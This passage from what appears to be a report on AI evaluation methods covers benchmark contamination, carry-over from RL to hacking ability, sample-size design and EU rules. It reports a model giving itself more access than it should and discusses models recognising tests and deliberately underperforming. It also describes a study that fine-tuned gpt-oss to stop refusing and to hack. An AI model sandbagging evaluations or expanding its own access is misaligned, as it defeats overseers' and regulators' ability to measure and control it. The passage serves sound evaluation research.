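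The match could mean that hacking ability grew out of software ability, as in Epoch AI's "deep" world, or that companies had trained their models for both, as in its "contingent" world. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded AISI's trend for hacking, so a forecast based on that trend would have underestimated both models.

Training a model without security tasks would measure carry-over more directly than any correlation. In the example above, the copy trained without those tasks still improved by 28 points at hacking. If it had also improved by 14 points on a public coding benchmark, each point on that benchmark would have come with 2 points of hacking ability that nobody had trained for. Developers would have to repeat the experiment on other models to check whether the ratio holds, since transfer from mathematics was positive for some starting models and negative for others.

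## What a better benchmark would need

Each kind of error in a score gain has its own remedy. Evaluators have tried most of these remedies, but usually one at a time.

| What can distort the gain | Remedy | Closest example so far |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of published items | Fresh items as hard as the public ones | GSM1k |
| Leaks of the fresh items | Private items, with a record of who has seen them | CAISI's PortBench |
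| Familiarity with one format | Tests at increasing distance from the training tasks | Chen and colleagues' five bands of mathematics problems |
| Differences between models that RL did not cause | One model tested before and after RL, with equal tools and budget | Huan and colleagues' Qwen3 experiment |
| Unequal practice | The same task practice for every model | *Train-before-Test* |
| Faulty marking | Audited graders | *SWE-Bench Pro V2* |
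| Help or hindrance from the test software | Reported harnesses | ARC Prize's two results for GPT-6 Astra |
| Direct practice that looks like carry-over | Disclosure of training domains | Tulu 3 |

### Fresh items and private items

New items reveal memorisation only if they are as hard as the public ones. Evaluators can check this with models that predate both sets. Suppose these older models score 3 points lower on the new set, on average, and a recent model scores 9 points lower. Difficulty explains about 3 of the 9 points, and the other 6 could come from memorisation or chance. This check works poorly for very hard items, because older models that fail nearly everything in both sets will score about the same on each, even if one set is harder.

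Writing the items takes a lot of expert work in specialised subjects. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of laboratory troubleshooting for which biologists with PhDs wrote out procedures that they had used themselves and that nobody could find online. Of more than 100 procedures, 52 passed a quality check, and each of these had three questions. Twelve other experts then answered one question per procedure to provide a human score.

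SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, shares some of its tasks with nobody and regularly compares models' scores on those tasks with their scores on the ones it shares. It also adds canary strings to its tests. These are unique pieces of text that help developers find a document and remove it from their training data, so they work only if developers look for them.

A better benchmark would record who has had a copy of each item, when they had it, and whether the item has passed through a developer's servers. If a model did better on items its developer had handled than on equally hard items that nobody there had seen, a leak would be the likely cause. The benchmark would need a constant supply of new items, because each test of a closed model exposes more of them to its developer.

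### Distance, practice and disclosure

A series of tests increasingly distant from the training data (fresh items, a new format, another domain) shows how far a gain extends. Chen and colleagues similarly recommend benchmarks that are difficult, balanced and robust to a change in the kind of question. Evaluators have to rank the tests by distance before they see any scores, which requires knowing what the model trained on.

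Developers can name the domains they train on without revealing the tasks themselves, which they may consider trade secrets. For example, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that a technical error affected about 8% of the model's RL episodes, and that those episodes involved computer use, office-related tasks and a small set of science and engineering tasks. A table with the share of episodes in every domain, including security, would reveal little more.

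Testing the same model before and after RL removes the differences in pretraining that confound comparisons between companies. Usually only the developer can run this test. The starting model should first be taught, briefly, the answer format and how to use the tools, or the measured gain will include the boxed-answer effect. Both versions should be compared at several token budgets, with the same budget for each version every time, so that a tight cap does not penalise longer reasoning.

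Equal practice, as in *Train-before-Test*, costs computing power for each model, and evaluators can provide it themselves only if they can train the model.

*Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, recommends checking automatic graders' scores against human judgement on a representative sample. The sample has to include failures as well as passes, because a grader can reject correct answers as well as accept wrong ones. If reviewers check 200 random passes and reject 10, about 5% of all passes are wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 8%.

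The International Network also says that scoring should be the same for every model, but that prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. This helps with the dispute over harnesses, because an evaluator could publish one result from a common harness, for comparing models, and another from the harness that suits the model best. ARC Prize did roughly this for Astra, and both results were useful.

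### Measuring a model after deliberate training

A model can score low on a dangerous task because it refuses, because it has never used the tools, or because it lacks the ability. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can use further training to fix the first two problems and perhaps part of the third. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how capable such training could make it at dangerous tasks.

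They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good RL software and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then trained the larger version of gpt-oss in that role:

1. A round of RL rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities.
2. For biology, they continued RL on questions and tasks from the field, with a web browser.
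3. For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, with a command line and a browser. They stopped training according to the model's score on Cybench, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

Biology scores rose substantially on several tests. On one written test, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer, and the trained version beat the estimated expert score of 20%. Most of the improvement came from ending refusals and adding a browser, so it was largely elicitation. The trained model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

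The hacking results hardly changed. The score on professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and the model solved none of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues found that most failures had little to do with security. The model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools or gave up on promising approaches. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. That many attempts might be practical for an attacker searching published code, but not for one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

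Both trained versions did worse overall than o3, an OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk level. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach that level in either field. The study contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

The method gives better evidence of what an attacker could do than a test of the released model, but it can still give an underestimate. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, their harness was simple and they had no examples of real zero-day flaws. They also didn't train the rival open models this way, so the comparison understates what an attacker could do with those models.

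The hacking result is slight evidence that Mythos Preview's skill came from general improvement rather than practice. Direct practice did little for gpt-oss, which had already had extensive general RL, and its remaining weaknesses were general. But 264 challenges are very few compared with what a leading developer could build, and a stronger model might have learned more from them.

For dangerous capabilities, evaluators could therefore report a model's score as released, its score without refusals and its score after targeted training. A large gap between the first and last scores would mean that the ordinary test is a poor measure of what an attacker could achieve. Targeted training can also inflate the score, because a model that has practised capture-the-flag puzzles may improve more at puzzles than at real attacks. The final test should include tasks unlike those it practised, such as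 the simulated networks used here.

### A design for one question

Suppose a developer wants to know whether RL on office and coding tasks raises a model's hacking ability. It could take one starting model and train three kinds of copy for the same number of steps:

- The work copy trains on office and coding tasks, with every security task removed.
- The control copy trains on text games in the same harness, so that it gets equally used to the tools and to long attempts.
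- The security copy trains on hacking exercises.

The security copy is a check on the test itself. If it is no better at hacking than the control copy, either its training was too weak or the test cannot detect a gain, and a flat result for the work copy would mean little. The gpt-oss study makes this a realistic worry. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes such positive controls. It also describes a null test that compares two samples from the same model, so any difference must be noise.

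The starting model and all the copies then take four groups of tests:

1. Public coding and office benchmarks
2. Fresh private items of the same kinds, matched in difficulty
3. Coding and office items in an unfamiliar format and harness
4. Private hacking tasks, with separate scores for finding flaws and exploiting them

Evaluators give the hacking tests twice. Between the two rounds, every model gets the same short practice on other hacking exercises. The main comparison is

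carry-over = hacking score of the work copy − hacking score of the control copy

after that practice. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for the work copy's lead over the control copy.

| Hypothesis | Public | Fresh | New format | Hacking before practice | Hacking after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked items | Up | Flat | Flat | Flat | Flat |
| Familiarity with the format | Up | Up | Flat | Flat | Flat |
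| Better office and coding skill only | Up | Up | Up | Flat | Flat |
| Better use of existing hacking skill | Up | Up | Up | Up | Flat |
| Carry-over to hacking | Up | Up | Up | Up | Up |
| Hidden carry-over to hacking | Up | Up | Up | Flat | Up |

"Up" means the whole 95% confidence interval is above zero, and "flat" means the whole interval is below 5 points. An interval from 1 to 4 points meets both definitions and would mean a real but small gain. An interval from −2 to 8 meets neither, so the result is inconclusive.

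Hidden carry-over is the most worrying result. The work copy would look no more dangerous than the control copy in an ordinary test, so a regulator who saw only the first round would miss that a little training would make it a better hacker.

If RL on text games also makes a model better at hacking, subtracting the control copy's score will hide part of the effect, so the evaluators should also compare the work copy with the starting model.

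### How many items the design needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of items. In a simplified form,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. V is the comparison's variance per item. A right-or-wrong score near 50% has a variance of 0.25, so the difference between two independent scores has a V of 0.5. Detecting a 5-point difference then takes about 1,570 items per score.

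One direct way to measure overfitting is to subtract the gain on fresh items from the gain on public ones. This comparison involves four scores, two for each gain. V is then 1, and each score needs about 3,140 independent items.

No collection of hacking tasks mentioned so far is nearly that large, but the evaluator can give both models the same items. An unusually hard item then lowers both scores, so most of its effect cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that using the same items typically reduces V for two scores to about 0.25. The larger part of what remained was usually randomness in the models' answers, much of which the evaluator can average out with repeated attempts.

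| Design | Items to compare two scores | Items to compare two gains |
|---|---|---|
| Different items for each score, one attempt | 1,570 per score | 3,140 per score |
| Same items for both models, one attempt | 785 | 1,570 per test |
| Same items for both models, ten attempts | 220 | 440 per test |

The last row assumes that the choice of items contributes half as much noise as the randomness in the answers, measured as standard errors. Wang found that it typically contributed less on MATH-500. For two models trained from the same checkpoint and tested on SWE-bench Verified, it contributed only about a sixth as much, which would reduce the number of items needed from 220 to about 100. But long RL on different tasks may make the copies less alike, so planning for 220 items is safer.

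With 220 items, the developer could also show that carry-over is small. If the true difference is zero, the whole interval has an 80% chance of falling below 5 points.

These numbers assume that the items are independent. Ten flaws in the same program are not, because a model that understands the program may find them all. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error on one reading test three times as large. A standard error twice as large would quadruple the number of items. (Miller's advice that new tests contain at least 1,000 questions comes from an example with a small arithmetic slip. The variance there should be 1/12 instead of 1/9, which lowers the answer from 969 questions to about 730.)

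Adding test items cannot make up for too few training runs. Two copies of a model trained on the same tasks with different random seeds may differ, and on one question-answering test Wang found significant differences between such copies more often than expected by chance. A developer that trains only one copy of each kind can show that the two models differ, but not that the office tasks caused the difference. Training three copies of each kind would be a reasonable minimum, and for a leading model this would probably be the largest cost of the design.

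Published comparisons often fail to meet much simpler standards. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such analyses, re-examined one public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

### Anthropic's account of contamination

*Alignment Risk Update* also describes how Anthropic tries to stop training from spoiling its alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as intended. These are not capability benchmarks, but the problem is the same, because a model trained on such an evaluation could learn to pass it without behaving well elsewhere. Anthropic calls this "Goodharting".

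The company uses canary strings to keep public alignment datasets out of training. It also reports that it built no clones or near-clones of its alignment evaluations for training. Excluding clones is stricter than most contamination checks because it also rules out training on the test task.

Anthropic recognises that repeated adjustment can cause overfitting even if no test item enters the training data. When it fixes a problem, it therefore separates the source of new training data from the simple test that recreates the problem and guides the work, and from a set of audits and monitoring that isn't used to develop the fix. When staff saw Mythos Preview take unwanted actions in early internal use, such as giving itself more access than it should have, Anthropic added RL environments that penalised such actions. It designed these environments to be unlike its evaluations and didn't check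 them against any evaluation during development.

Anthropic concludes that the risk of this kind of overfitting was low. The procedure is sensible, but Anthropic is judging its own work, and the public version has redactions. A separation can also fail by accident, as in the 8% error, where reward code in the affected episodes could read the model's private reasoning, which Anthropic had meant to keep out of training.

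A ban on near-clones would be harder to apply to capability benchmarks. Customers want models that can repair software, so a company cannot avoid training on tasks that resemble SWE-bench. It could still set aside some capability tests that it never uses to choose training tasks or model versions.

### What the EU's code of practice requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers several of these points. The code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and companies may show compliance with the AI Act in other ways. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules began on 2 August 2026.

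The International Network notes that the code's Appendix 3 requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, a result is internally valid if it reflects the model's performance and not a leak or a broken grader, externally valid if it holds under real conditions, and reproducible if someone else could obtain it. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that may help with all three.

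According to Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the appendix requires elicitation that matches what potential attackers could do, for example by fine-tuning the model. Signatories must also try to minimise deception by the model during the test.

The main text of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) adds some relevant commitments:

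- Benchmarks are only one possible method, and signatories must also do open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour.
- The safety margin must allow for the possibility that the evaluation drew out too little of the model's ability. If targeted training had typically added 15 points in the past, for example, a margin of 5 would be hard to defend.
- After release, signatories must not train on the inputs or outputs of independent evaluators' tests without permission.
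- Before release, they must give the EU's AI Office a high-level description of the model's training method and data.

These rules address private items and elicitation quite directly. They are weaker on disclosure, because a company could give a high-level description of its data without revealing how many RL tasks involved security. The description also goes to the AI Office, not the public, though that may be enough for a regulator that wants to know how much a benchmark differs from the training tasks.

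Independent evaluators must normally assess the model as well. Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the access they should receive, including access to versions with the fewest safety measures. Those versions would help them tell whether a model is refusing a task or can't do it. To measure what RL added, they would also need the model from before RL.

### Objections to private and dangerous tests

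Outsiders cannot check a private test for faulty graders or a biased choice of tasks. Engineers were able to find the faults in SWE-bench Pro because it was public, and a private benchmark with as many faults might keep them for years. An evaluator could publish a random sample of items after retiring them, and let a second evaluator inspect the rest. These checks would help with past results more than with current ones.

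Private items may also leak through a developer's servers, a risk that ARC Prize accepts with its semi-private puzzles. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that developers need to protect their models and evaluators their questions, and argues that current arrangements protect evaluators poorly. It considers using cryptography and special hardware to run tests without exposing either. For now, evaluators depend on developers' promises not to keep or train on the items. They can partly check those promises by mixing used and unused items in the next test. If the developer's next model gains much more on the used items, some of them have probably leaked.

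Some test items are too dangerous to publish, even after evaluators retire them. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to consider withholding safety-critical datasets and testing methods that could help malicious actors. They can publish harmless counterparts instead, and most of the biology tests in the gpt-oss study were harmless proxies. But readers then have to trust the evaluator about how closely results on the harmless versions match results on the dangerous ones.

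The sample sizes above are difficult to reach with hard tasks, because the most realistic ones are few and expensive. Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100 tasks, and AISI has a handful of cyber ranges. Wang argues that a single success at a nearly impossible task is informative, but that the usual statistics apply once models succeed fairly often. This is a reply to people who think small tests are acceptable if the tasks are too hard to guess. An attempt that takes hours and ends in a pass or a fail also gives very little information. Counting completed steps, as AISI does on its ranges, gives more, but the steps of one attempt are related and don't count as separate items.

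A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, for example by deliberately doing badly. Anthropic thought that Mythos Preview could probably recognise its secret-keeping tests as tests. A version trained to comply with harmful requests did slightly worse on one of them than the main model, so refusals were probably not lowering the main model's score. But Anthropic had done no training on those tasks, and said it could not rule out deliberate underperformance for other reasons.

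RL on the task can partly correct for deliberate underperformance. A model that holds back on some attempts and succeeds on others will get rewards only for the successes, so training should make it hold back less. If it fails on purpose every time, RL has no successes to reinforce, and an evaluator sees the same results as if the model were unable to do the task. Supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions might then produce some successes for RL to reinforce. Anthropic also warns that training directly against the monitor in its secrecy tests would make the model unrealistically good at those tests, so training away underperformance may inflate the score.
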